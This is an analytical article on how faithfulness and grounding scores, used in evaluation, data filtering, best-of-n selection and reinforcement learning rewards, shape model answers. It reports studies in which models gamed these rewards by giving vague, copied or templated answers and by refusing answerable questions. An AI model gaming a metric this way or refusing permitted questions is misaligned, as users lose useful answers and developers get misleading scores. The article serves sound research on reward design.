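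The model could raise its score by inventing answers to the remaining 18%. Even if a perfect grounding check rejected them all, its score would not fall. The original FACTS judges passed 32% to 56% of ungrounded responses. If they passed the invented answers at the same rate, the model's score would rise by 6 to 10 points, to between 88% and 92%.

Langfuse's remedy is to record refusals as a separate score, so developers can see when they become more common. But the score doesn't show whether the refusals are justified. A rise could mean that the model has become evasive, or that users have started asking about things the documents don't cover.

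Another solution is to test unanswerable questions separately and make "I don't know" the passing answer for them. Fox (2024), in *Evaluating RAG chat apps*, describes a tool that does this. GPT-4 helps write questions of several kinds:

- questions on unrelated subjects that the model can answer from its training
- similar questions on subjects close to the sources, which are more tempting to answer
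- questions related to the sources whose answers are neither there nor public
- nonsensical questions

The developer then has to check the list of generated questions. Fox replaced many of them with ones whose answers were definitely not in the sources. A judge rates each response from one star, for a complete and confident answer, to five, for a plain admission of ignorance. A response passes with four or five stars.

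Fox's chat app, which used a blog to answer questions, passed 68% of the time with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Changing its instructions didn't help, but switching to GPT-4 raised the rate to 75%. When asked for a good way to learn the programming language Go, which the blog doesn't cover, the app originally suggested the blog's resources on other subjects. With GPT-4, it said it didn't know. Both models are now old, but the method doesn't depend on them.

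The judge doesn't need to see the source here, because the developer already knows that the source lacks the answers. The same rating would be useless on answerable questions, where answer E would get five stars. A developer therefore needs both sets of questions and a pass rate for each. This works for testing before release, but users don't label their questions as answerable or unanswerable, so screening live replies requires a judge that checks the source for an answer.

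### The least that passes

Even a perfect eligibility check can only pass or fail a response, so it doesn't reward a model for writing more than the minimum needed to pass. "Revenue fell because the Ohio plant closed" answers the question and is fully grounded. It omits the lapsed contract and gives no figures, but it gets the same result as answer A, with fewer chances of a mistake.

The next table again uses the model that gets each claim right 95% of the time, under all-or-nothing grading. It compares three responses, assuming the grounding check is perfect and any response with a real reason is eligible. For the vague response, it uses the lowest pass rate consistent with the FACTS test, in which the judges unanimously rejected at most 19% of the apparently ineligible responses.

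| Response | Passes eligibility | Passes grounding | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, like answer C | 81% | 100% | 81% |
| One fact | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| All five facts | 100% | 77% | 77% |

With an eligibility check this weak, the vague response passes both checks more often than the complete one. A perfect eligibility check would reduce the vague response's pass rate to 0%, but the one-fact response would still pass more often than the complete one. Each added fact multiplies the chance of passing the grounding check by 0.95, so it raises the overall pass rate only if it increases the chance of passing the eligibility check by more than about 5% of its current value. That is impossible once a response is certain to pass the eligibility check.

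An evaluator can raise the minimum an answer must meet to pass. Langfuse's rule does this for multi-part questions, but "Why did revenue fall?" is a single question, and an answer that gives one cause could still pass. Even if an answer must include half the essential facts, as in FACTS Multimodal, it gets no credit for including the other half. Requiring every essential fact would reject many useful answers over one omission, and the evaluator would again need the list of facts that an eligibility check was meant to avoid.

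## Training and filtering on a faithfulness score alone

A grounding score affects how a model writes only when developers use it to choose between answers. They can do this by deleting low-scoring examples from training data, showing the user only the highest-scoring of several sampled answers, or using the score as a reward in reinforcement learning. All three methods favour whatever kind of writing most reliably scores well, which may be careful but may also be short, copied from the source or vague.

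### Filtering training data

Suppose the earlier model, which gets each claim right 95% of the time, produces a training set with equal numbers of one-claim, five-claim and twenty-claim answers. All-or-nothing grading passes 95%, 77% and 36% of them respectively. After filtering, twenty-claim answers make up 17% of the set instead of a third, and the average answer has 5.8 claims instead of 8.7. If each new model copies the filtered mix of lengths and the developer filters its output again, then after five rounds of filtering, 73% of the answers have one claim and fewer than 1% have twenty, although accuracy per claim hasn't changed.

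If the pass mark is instead a support precision of 0.9, one-claim answers still pass 95% of the time and five-claim answers 77%, because a single error lowers a five-claim answer's precision to 0.8. Twenty-claim answers pass 92% of the time because they can contain two errors and still reach 0.9.

One round of filtering seems to change little. Roit and colleagues at Google tested this in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. Their main dataset, XSum, has about 200,000 BBC articles and uses each article's opening sentence as the summary of the rest. Their entailment classifier accepted only 60% of the training summaries. A model trained only on those wrote summaries averaging 20.7 tokens, compared with 21.7 for a model trained on everything. Human raters found 31% of the filtered model's summaries fully supported, compared with 27%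 for the other model, a difference within the margin of error.

The classifier's leniency probably explains part of this. The raters judged only 24% of a sample of the original XSum summaries to be fully supported. If the training set is similar, at least three fifths of the summaries that passed the filter would have failed a human check.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) got an even smaller effect when they sampled eight answers per prompt and trained a model on the most accurate one. The share of wrong claims in its long answers fell from 61.9% to 60.9%. Their models answered from memory, so the experiment tested factual accuracy, not faithfulness to a supplied source.

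Developers can also train on pairs of answers, with the higher-scoring one marked as preferred. A model may then learn some other difference between the two, such as length. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) notes that abstentions and substantive answers often differ greatly in length. Rewriting the rejected answers to match the length and structure of the preferred ones, while keeping the grounding failure, improved the resulting reward model. Chen and colleagues used only pairs in which the answers' lengths differed by less than 10%.

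### Picking the best of several answers

Suppose a model produces answers A to E and the developer keeps the one with the highest support precision. With a perfect checker, A, C and D tie at 1. A random tie-break then picks the complete answer one time in three, or one time in four if abstentions pass by default.

An imperfect checker makes this worse, because a detailed answer contains more true claims that the checker might reject. The table assumes a checker that accepts 89% of supported claims and 33% of unsupported ones, roughly the rates Hobbs and Hinson measured for two models. It also assumes independent errors, random tie-breaking and a score of 0 for E.

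| Answer | Chance of a perfect score | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|
| A (all five facts) | 56% | 20% |
| B ("six weeks") | 21% | 7% |
| C ("challenges") | 89% | 37% |
| D ("may have played a part") | 89% | 37% |
| E ("does not say why") | 0% | 0% |

Selection can favour short answers even when the checker is perfect and length has no effect on average precision. If each claim a model makes has a 95% chance of being right, a one-claim answer and a twenty-claim answer both have an expected score of 0.95, but the long answer usually contains at least one mistake and the short one usually contains none. The short answer scores higher 61% of the time, the long one scores higher 5% of the time, and they tie the rest of the time.

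*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) found this preference in a real judge, GPT-5.1, which scored answers to 50 questions. The researchers generated the answers under three prompts that differed only in requested length. The concise answers had higher raw faithfulness than the verbose ones, but the order reversed once the researchers adjusted for length. They attribute the original gap to short answers containing fewer claims to check.

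Some systems apply an entailment score while generating an answer. *Self-Correcting RAG* (2026) describes a search over candidate answers that averages a score over each candidate's sentences and heavily penalizes contradictions. If the existing sentences already score the maximum, adding another supported sentence does not raise the average.

Answers can also score well by copying from the passages. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, sampled eight answers per question from four open models. Picking the answer with the largest share of supported sentences increased the amount of copied text for every model and on all four sets of questions. In an existing collection of 131,087 human-labelled sentences, 1.9% of the copied sentences contained errors, compared with 12.2% of those in the models' own words. Copied sentences can be highly specific, so selecting answers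 with more copying doesn't necessarily mean selecting vaguer ones.

### An entailment reward for summaries

Reinforcement learning can apply much stronger pressure, because the model generates new answers throughout training and can find ways to score well that were rare at the start. One way is to drop its least certain claims. Suppose an answer makes twenty claims, ten with a 99% chance of being right and ten with a 91% chance. Dropping the less certain ten raises the answer's expected precision from 0.95 to 0.99, and its chance of passing a grade that requires every claim to be right from 35% to 90%.

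Roit and colleagues ran an early large test of this with summaries. They started from T5 models already trained to summarise and used a reward with two parts:

reward = (1 − α) × log P(entailed) + α × log(P₀ ÷ P)

P(entailed) is the classifier's probability that the article entails the summary. P₀ is the probability that the starting model gives to the summary, and P is the probability that the model in training gives to it. The second part, known as a KL penalty, lowers the reward when the model in training comes to favour a summary that the starting model would rarely write.

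The table shows results on XSum for an 11-billion-parameter T5. Three raters judged each of 100 summaries per model, and the margins of error on their ratings are about 5 points.

| | Starting model | Stronger penalty (α = 0.2) | Weaker penalty (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the classifier | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Summary words that also appear in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
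| Fully supported, according to people | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Captures the main idea | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Concise | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |

These results are evidence that the score can rise without the summaries getting worse. The weaker penalty allowed the biggest changes, and people preferred the resulting summaries on every quality in the table. Their ratings of support rose by 29 points, almost as much as the classifier's, although the classifier was far more lenient throughout. The average length of copied passages rose only slightly.

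The two trained models also differed in sampling temperature, so the differences between them can't be attributed to the penalty alone. When the researchers varied the penalty at a fixed temperature, weaker penalties still led to more entailment, shorter summaries and more words from the article.

The ratings don't rule out a loss of detail. Raters judged whether a summary captured the main idea and whether it contained anything unnecessary, so dropping a true but secondary detail wouldn't lower the first rating and may raise the second. To see what the more strongly penalised model was changing, Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose classifier verdict had flipped during training, mostly from "not entailed" to "entailed". In 27 of them the model had left out a detail, such as a time or place, and in 13 it had replaced a detail with something broader. One summary originally described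 two astronauts landing in Florida, and the later version described them returning to Earth.

An entailment score rewards this kind of weakening, but here it was often an improvement. The original XSum summaries contain many details that aren't in the rest of the article, and the starting model had learned to add such details too. Removing an invented location makes a summary better, even though it also makes it vaguer.

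On Reddit posts, the classifier already accepted 94.1% of the starting model's summaries, so training had less room to improve them. It raised the acceptance rate to 99.4% and shortened the summaries only from 27.7 to 26.6 tokens. An earlier model trained on human preferences instead of entailment wrote 37.1-token summaries of the same posts.

### What held the summariser in place

The penalty explains much of this stability. For a reward of this form, the best possible model writes each summary with a probability proportional to

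P₀ × P(entailed)^((1 − α) ÷ α)

The exponent is 4 when α is 0.2 and 9 when α is 0.1. Suppose the starting model writes one detailed summary 50 times as often as one vague summary, and the classifier gives them entailment probabilities of 0.7 and 0.95. The detailed summary remains about 15 times as common as the vague one with the stronger penalty (α = 0.2), and about three times as common with the weaker one (α = 0.1). With no penalty, the model writes only the summaries with the highest entailment probability, so the detailed summary disappears.

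The protection therefore depends on how well the starting model has learned what a summary looks like. Roit and colleagues repeated the training with T5 models of three sizes, using the same settings. Summary length changed only slightly for the 11-billion-parameter and 770-million-parameter models, but the 220-million-parameter model ended up writing summaries half as long as the reference ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can better satisfy both parts of the reward, and that a larger starting model gives lower probabilities to uninformative or copied summaries.

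The task probably helped as well. XSum summaries are single sentences, and the main clause and participants usually stayed the same throughout training. A model can't drop many claims from one sentence before nothing is left, but it can drop whole sentences from a long answer.

### Training on faithfulness to retrieved passages

Pham and colleagues tested longer answers with current open models. Each model received a question and several passages and wrote eight answers. The reward for each answer was the share of its sentences that a checker found supported. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that makes an answer more likely if it scores above its group's average.

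The table shows results on ASQA, a set of questions that call for long answers. "Copied" is the share of words that fall in runs of at least five words matching the passages. "Vacuous" is the share of supported sentences in the model's own words that the checker would also accept if the question were the only source. The last column is the share of the known short answers that appear in the response.

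| Model and training | Reward | Copied | Words | Vacuous | Refusals | Known answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Preference pairs | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |
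| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 87.3 | 45.5% | 24 | 25.8% | 7.0% | 35.2% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 99.8 | 4.6% | 8 | 58.9% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Without a penalty, both models nearly reached the maximum reward but became much less useful. Qwen learned to copy a short extract. Llama almost stopped copying and instead used a template whose most common sentences included "A song was released." Llama's result is the clearest case of a model learning to write like answer C. Qwen's share of vacuous sentences fell slightly, which shows that vagueness isn't inevitable.

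The KL penalty prevented the collapse, but Qwen's answers still became a fifth shorter and emptier, and its refusals more than doubled. With the coefficient of 0.04 used in training, the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty makes an answer about 12 times as likely, relative to the starting model, for a gain of 0.1 in reward. Removing the one unsupported sentence from a ten-sentence answer produces that gain. Pham and colleagues argue that a larger coefficient would reduce the improvement as well as the use of the shortcut.

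Penalizing copying in the reward reduced Qwen's copying to 11.8%, but the model then refused 64.5% of the questions, and 67.4% of its supported sentences were vacuous. Preference training led to more copying even when the two answers in each pair contained almost equal amounts of copied text.

With the KL penalty, the shortcut also differed between models. Averaged over five sets of questions, the refusal rate of the smaller Qwen3.5-4B rose from 5.3% to 43.9%, and its answers shrank from 104 words to 59. The two Llama models refused slightly less than before and copied more.

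Some of the new refusals may have been justified. They were most common on ELI5 and ExpertQA, and Song, Sim and colleagues found that the passages for about four in five ELI5 questions lack the answer. But refusals by Qwen3.5-4B also rose from 3.0% to 22.7% on ClapNQ, which was tested using only questions that its passages answer, so many of the new refusals were unjustified. An answer counted as a refusal only if every sentence in it declined to answer, so these figures wouldn't show a rise in hedges like the one in answer D.

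After training with the KL penalty, a separate judge found fewer unsupported claims among the sentences that all four models wrote in their own words. But three of the four also wrote fewer supported sentences per answer. Two language-model judges that compared whole answers preferred the untrained models, giving the trained ones win rates of about 43%. Unlike Roit and colleagues' raters, these judges compared answers from models that made relatively few mistakes to begin with.

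#### Studies that leave length and abstention unmeasured

Other recent work on faithfulness to a given context is less informative on this question. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on 10,000 synthetic questions with short answers that a program could check against known answers. When this accuracy check was the main reward, the models learned to copy fragments of the context even when asked for a long response. GPT-4o's quality rating of their long responses fell from 64.3 to 23.5, and the researchers left the faithfulness score blank because the fragments had made it meaningless. The final method also rewards a long answer if a model can find the correct short answer in it, which raised the quality rating to 79.7. The main results don't include answer length, specificity or abstention rates.

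Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, trained summarisers on pairs of similar summaries, keeping a pair only if two scorers agreed on which summary was more faithful. They report no sudden loss of summarising ability in the smallest model, which had 406 million parameters. Because the summaries in each pair are similar, the model has little chance to learn that shorter is better, but it could still learn to write the vaguer "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". The evaluation would not detect this because it measures factual consistency and coherence, but not length or specificity.

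### Evidence from answers written from memory

Studies of factual accuracy provide more data on which claims models drop, although the models in these studies answer without a source. Chen and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 if a checker found no contradiction between its answer and documents retrieved from the web, and 0 otherwise. The average number of claims in a biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model had mostly removed incorrect claims, as in the example where the model can tell safe claims from doubtful ones.

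All-or-nothing grading penalizes long answers more heavily than support precision (the share of claims that are supported) does, but in this experiment it lowered answer quality less. When the researchers used support precision as the reward, the model wrote more general, obviously true statements, and its win rate on a test of overall answer quality fell from 54.7% to 42.2%. With the all-or-nothing reward, the rate was 53.9%. A likely reason is that adding safe statements raises precision but doesn't improve the all-or-nothing grade of an answer that contains a mistake. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) also found that a reward for precision alone added supported facts but left the model with a win rate of only 43.5%.

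The all-or-nothing reward still needed a penalty for drift. In one comparison, a penalty coefficient of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers, and raising it to 0.003 prevented this. When allowed to abstain, the model learned to do so on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, but it gave slightly fewer correct answers overall.

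Independent tests are less encouraging. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained one Llama model with five published methods and found no substantial improvement from any of them. They used smaller training budgets than the original papers and ran each method once, so the methods might do better at full scale. FLAME, one of the five, ranks answers to factual requests by support precision. It cut the average number of claims in a biography from 27.6 to 23.5, but support precision didn't rise. On a set of hard short questions, abstentions rose from 81% to 85% and the share of correct answers stayed about the same.

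Another method, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, plus smaller terms for things such as format. Under this scoring, answering earns more on average than abstaining only when the model has more than a two-thirds chance of being right, which a small model rarely has on hard questions. Every run that used the published learning rate, or skipped a preliminary stage of ordinary training, collapsed into refusals.

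The model trained with a third method, FAITH, shortened its answers to a word or a short sentence, probably because its training targets were short and its reward accepted any answer contained in the correct one. Its biographies averaged 0.6 claims each. Their support precision was the highest in the comparison, at 37.4% against 35.1% for the untrained model, but the F-score at K, counting only relevant claims, fell from 0.33 to 0.04.

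## Rewards that pay for information as well as support

If a reward measures only support, the model has no reason to include a detail that it could omit or state vaguely. Developers who want informative answers add another measure to the reward, such as coverage, the number of supported claims, or a judge's preference between two answers. The results depend on which measure they add and how they combine it with the support score.

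### Ways to combine the two aims

There are five common ways to combine them:

- **Weighted sum:** w × support precision + (1 − w) × coverage, with w between 0 and 1
- **Product:** support precision × coverage
- **F-score:** the harmonic mean of support precision and coverage
- **Gate:** coverage if the source supports every claim, and 0 otherwise
- **Comparison:** 1 if a judge prefers the response to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise

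The table scores the five answers about revenue. For the comparison, the reference answer is "Revenue fell because the Ohio plant closed."

| Answer | Weighted sum (w = 0.5) | Product | F-score | Gate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (all five facts) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B ("six weeks") | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0 | 1, or 0 if the judge objects to the error |
| C ("challenges") | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
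| D ("may have played a part") | 0.5 or 0.6 | 0 or 0.2 | 0 or 0.33 | 0 or 0.2 | 0 |
| E ("does not say why") | 0, or 0.5 if abstentions pass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every method gives answer A full marks, but they treat B and C differently. The weighted sum gives C half marks for its full support, even though it has no coverage. If w is above 0.8, C scores higher than B. The product and the F-score are both zero whenever coverage is zero, so C gets no marks.

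The gate gives B and C the same score, so an answer with one mistake gets no credit for its four correct facts. This can also slow training, because if every answer in a GRPO group contains a mistake, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from them.

A comparison needs no list of facts, but it can't distinguish an excellent answer from one that is barely better than the reference.

### How sure a model has to be

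Suppose a correct specific claim earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and a safe vague version earns s. If the model has a probability p of getting the detail right, stating it earns p on average. Being specific therefore pays when

p > s

An entailment scorer gives a true vague claim full marks, so s is 1 and the model gains nothing by being specific. If s is 0, the model should always guess. A developer who wants the model to give a detail only when it is at least 80% sure should set s to 0.8.

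Penalising wrong details raises the threshold for including them, as it does for abstentions. With s at 0.5 and a penalty of 1, a detail needs a 75% chance of being correct.

The vague version may also be wrong. If it is right with probability q, the specific version has the higher expected score when p > s × q. In the earlier example, the model gave "five weeks" a 60% chance and "five or six weeks" a 95% chance, so the exact figure has the higher expected score only if a correct range scores less than 0.63.

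How a reward combines support and coverage determines how confident a model must be before stating a specific fact scores better than hedging. Suppose the model is sure of four of the five facts in answer A and must either state the fifth, the length of the closure, or write "for a time". The vague phrase counts as a supported claim but adds no coverage.

| Reward | "For a time" | Right length | Wrong length | State the length if p is above |
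|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support precision alone | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 100% |
| Weighted sum (w = 0.5) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 50% |
| Product | 0.8 | 1 | 0.64 | 44% |
| F-score | 0.89 | 1 | 0.8 | 44% |
| Gate | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 80% |

With the weighted sum, the threshold in this example is equal to w, the weight on support precision. The product and the F-score encourage a model to state details that are more likely wrong than right, which would be a poor choice for a medical summary. A developer can adjust the F-score with a parameter β:

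F-score at β = (1 + β²) × support precision × coverage ÷ (β² × support precision + coverage)

A β above 1 gives coverage more weight than support precision, and a β below 1 gives it less. Setting β to 0.5 raises the threshold in the example from 44% to 76%.

### Adding detail and relevance to precision

All of these formulas except the comparison need a list of the facts that matter. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* tested a reward that does without one. Its researchers, most of them at Meta, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before writing long answers. If S is the number of supported claims in an answer and N is the number of all its claims, then:

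reward = S ÷ (N + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × W

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail. In the third, W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one the original model wrote for the same question, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

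The reward includes a relevance term because a model can be precise and detailed without answering the question. In the extreme case, it could recite the same encyclopedia article to every user. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" in an early run, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

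The researchers checked claims with VeriScore, so the experiment measures factual accuracy against web search results, not grounding in a supplied source. VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, too slow for reinforcement learning, but running its steps in parallel cut this to under five seconds.

The researchers used another model to write 7,000 questions. For each of 3,000 questions, they sampled ten answers and fine-tuned Llama on the most precise one. They used the other 4,000 questions for reinforcement learning. The table shows averages over six sets of test questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, so 50% means no change in quality.

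| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
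| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone increased the number of supported claims but lowered the win rate. Adding the detail term raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate fell further, to 36.9%. The researchers read the answers and found more statements that were correct but general and less relevant to the question. Adding the relevance term instead raised the win rate to 54.4% and lowered precision by less than two points. The researchers chose this version as their main model, so their final reward has no explicit detail term.

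#### What the extra 1 does

The reward for precision didn't make answers shorter, possibly because the 1 in the denominator penalises terse answers. An answer whose only claim is correct earns 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5, while one with ten claims, all correct, earns 10 ÷ 11 ≈ 0.91. Amatya and colleagues, who retrained a model with this reward, also point out that it favours more claims at the same precision even when λ is 0.

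By this formula, adding a claim raises the expected precision term if the claim's chance of being correct is greater than S ÷ (N + 1). For a model with four correct claims out of four, a fifth raises the expected term if it has more than an 80% chance of being correct. Under plain support precision, a fifth claim could not raise the score because it would already be perfect.

The extra 1 can stop a model from writing one-line answers, but it gives little incentive to lengthen an answer that is already long. The preliminary fine-tuning had reduced the average to 17.5 supported claims, and reinforcement learning for precision then raised it to 30.0. At a constant precision of 70%, going from 17.5 claims in total to 30 would add only about 0.015 to the reward. General statements are a more likely cause of the growth, because each one that is almost certainly true raises both precision and the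 number of supported claims.

Neither the extra 1 nor the detail term rewards specificity, since "The plant closed for a time" and "The plant closed for five weeks" each add one supported claim. The precision term ranks answers A, B and C correctly, with scores of 0.83, 0.67 and 0.5. But C could still tie with A on both terms by adding four more vague, true claims, as it can under the F-score at K.

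The detail term also makes a model less cautious. Suppose an answer has 30 supported claims out of 40. With λ at 0, adding another claim raises the expected reward if the claim is at least 73% likely to be correct. The threshold falls to 72% with λ at 0.01 and 65% with λ at 0.1. This fits the last row of the table, where the model made 17.0 unsupported claims per answer, compared with 10.8 when the reward had no detail term.

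#### How well the result holds up

Because of the cost, the researchers didn't have people check the answers, but they did use different models for training and evaluation. During training, the original Llama model judged the comparisons and Llama-3.3-70B extracted and checked claims. In the final tests, GPT-4o and VeriScore's own models did this work. The change reduces the risk that the model learned the quirks of one judge, though both stages still use the same general method.

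Amatya and colleagues did not reproduce the gains. They trained for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original number, and adjusted only a small set of added weights. Precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. The average reward barely changed during training, so these results are more likely due to the limited training than to the reward itself.

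They used a language model to label "filler", meaning claims that are true but don't address the request. The reward was higher for biographies with more filler, as expected from its formula. But this short run doesn't show that the reward taught the model to write more of it. About 36% of the trained model's biographies contained filler, at the low end of the 36% to 46% range for methods that wrote long answers. The labels also overstate the problem, since people agreed with only 55% of the labeling model's decisions to mark a claim as irrelevant.

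They also trained one model with the relevance term and one without it, and found no measurable difference between them. The judge preferred the trained model's answers only about a third of the time, so the term added about 0.03 to the reward. The original experiment used ten times as much training, which gave such a small term more opportunity to take effect.

### Models that learned to say less

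Keeping answers detailed is harder when the grading is all-or-nothing. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, on a mixture of short questions and long questions with and without a source document. For long answers, the reward was 1 if a judge found every claim supported and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 for formatting errors and up to 0.2 for giving too little information.

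The table shows results on FACTS Grounding. The last column is calculated from the number of claims and the share that the judge found supported.

| Model | Answers with every claim supported | Claims per answer | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, before training | 35.0% | 14.2 | 12.1 |
| MiMo-7B, after training | 82.3% | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 47.1% | 8.5 | 7.1 |
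| Qwen3-4B, after training | 82.4% | 4.5 | 4.2 |

Both models became far more reliable, but their answers contained only about half as many supported claims. Wang and colleagues call this reward hacking, in which the models avoid errors by giving brief or uninformative answers.

The break-even rule explains why the penalty for low information didn't prevent this. A bare answer that is certain to pass scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A detailed answer avoids the penalty but scores zero if it contains a mistake, so it does better on average only if it has more than an 80% chance of being entirely correct. If each claim is right 95% of the time, an answer with four claims meets that threshold (0.95⁴ = 0.81), but one with five doesn't (0.95⁵ = 0.77). The trained models' averages of 4.5 and 6.2 claims are close to this limit, although the calculation assumes independent errors and the real ones probably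 weren't.

The trained models also refused more often. When asked to write biographies from memory, Qwen refused about 30% of the time and MiMo about 20%. The evaluation counts an answer with no claims as correct, so refusals could account for most of the increase in Qwen's accuracy on this test, from 5% to 44%.

#### Two attempts to bring the detail back

Wang and colleagues tried replacing the penalty with a pairwise reward. A judge, told to ignore accuracy, compared each answer with one from the original model, before this training, and the answer earned a point if the judge chose it as more informative. This reward did not add many claims. The researchers suspect that the original model's long answers contained so many errors that the judge kept choosing the shorter, more accurate ones despite the instruction.

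They also tried a claim-count ratio, which divides the number of claims in the answer by the number in the untrained model's answer, capped at 1. This made the answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy of the three methods on all three sets of long questions. The ratio counts unsupported claims too, so a model can raise it by guessing.

The failure of the pairwise reward is consistent with *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, where adding a comparison also left the number of supported claims almost unchanged (29.0, versus 30.0 without it). The comparison improved the choice of claims, which a claim count would not show.

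The evidence on rewarding the number of claims is more mixed. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* compared two rewards for a 14-billion-parameter model that answered from memory. With FActScore as the reward, the trained model won only 29.6% of comparisons with the original model on LongFact, a set of questions that need long answers. When the researchers added a term for the number of claims, the win rate rose to 70.3%, but precision fell from 78.0% to 75.7%. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, by contrast, rewarding detail made answers worse.

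The models' starting points may explain the difference. The 14-billion-parameter model's answers were short for this test, with coverage of about 0.4 against a target of 64 facts, so it probably had relevant facts left to add. The Llama model trained for precision already made 30 supported claims per answer, and much of what it added was off topic.

### Using a checklist as a reward

Scoring answers against a checklist of the facts they should contain avoids rewarding irrelevant claims. In a follow-up study, *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each write a checklist for every question, and used a third model to merge the two. Each point is required or optional. An answer earns up to 0.8 for covering the required points and, once it covers all of them, up to 0.2 more for optional ones.

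The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with five rewards. The next table gives the results on FACTS Grounding, averaged over two judges. "Supported" is the share of answers in which the document supports every claim.

| Reward | Qwen: supported | Coverage | Claims | DeepSeek: supported | Coverage | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 44% | 60% | 9.5 | 37% | 62% | 18.4 |
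| Support | 81% | 43% | 4.6 | 76% | 42% | 7.4 |
| Support, claim count, preference | 71% | 55% | 8.9 | 65% | 32% | 7.5 |
| Support and checklist | 61% | 72% | 13.8 | 78% | 73% | 16.5 |
| Support, checklist, preference | 58% | 75% | 15.4 | 77% | 70% | 13.7 |
| Checklist | 25% | 85% | 28.4 | 29% | 86% | 32.2 |

Rewarding support alone cut coverage by about a third in both models. Rewarding only the checklist tripled the number of claims Qwen made and left only a quarter of its answers fully supported.

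Compared with rewarding support alone, rewarding information as well as support raised Qwen's coverage by 29 points but lowered its support by 20. DeepSeek gained 31 points of coverage and lost no support, so a model doesn't always have to become less supported to be more informative. These results are more relevant to grounding than those from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* because each question has a source document.

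The third row adapts that paper's reward but replaces S ÷ (N + 1) with all-or-nothing grading, which makes the detail term very weak. Doubling an answer from 8 supported sentences to 16 raises the reward by only 0.06, while one unsupported sentence lowers it by a full point. The adapted reward's poor results with DeepSeek therefore aren't evidence against the original version.

Wang and colleagues used a weighted sum that gave half the weight to support and half to the checklist. By their formula, answer C would earn 0.5 for being fully supported, while answer B would earn only 0.32, assuming all five facts are required and the judge counts the wrong length as missing. The weighted sum again lets an answer score well on support alone, and the all-or-nothing support score makes this worse. A separate penalty for very short answers may have kept the models from exploiting this. The researchers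 added it after DeepSeek's answers shrank sharply within a few steps of training for support alone.

They argue that a sum works better than a gate because one unsupported sentence doesn't cancel the credit for coverage. The reasoning is sound, but they don't compare their sum with a reward that multiplies coverage by support. The test checklists were also made in the same way as the training ones, which may have inflated the gains in coverage. On creative writing, where the test used no checklist, Qwen's win rate against a fixed rival fell from 20.8% to 10.8% after training for support alone, but rose to 29.2% after training with all three terms.

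#### How much weight to give the checklist

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* varied the weights in a reward that combines three main scores: the share of a checklist of facts that the answer covers, its accuracy on the points it addresses, and the truthfulness of all its claims. Smaller terms control style and length. To make each checklist, the researchers sampled eight answers from the model before training and kept the claims that Wikipedia supported. The list therefore contains only facts that the model already knows, which limits the incentive to guess.

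The table shows results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Coverage is measured against a target of 32 supported claims.

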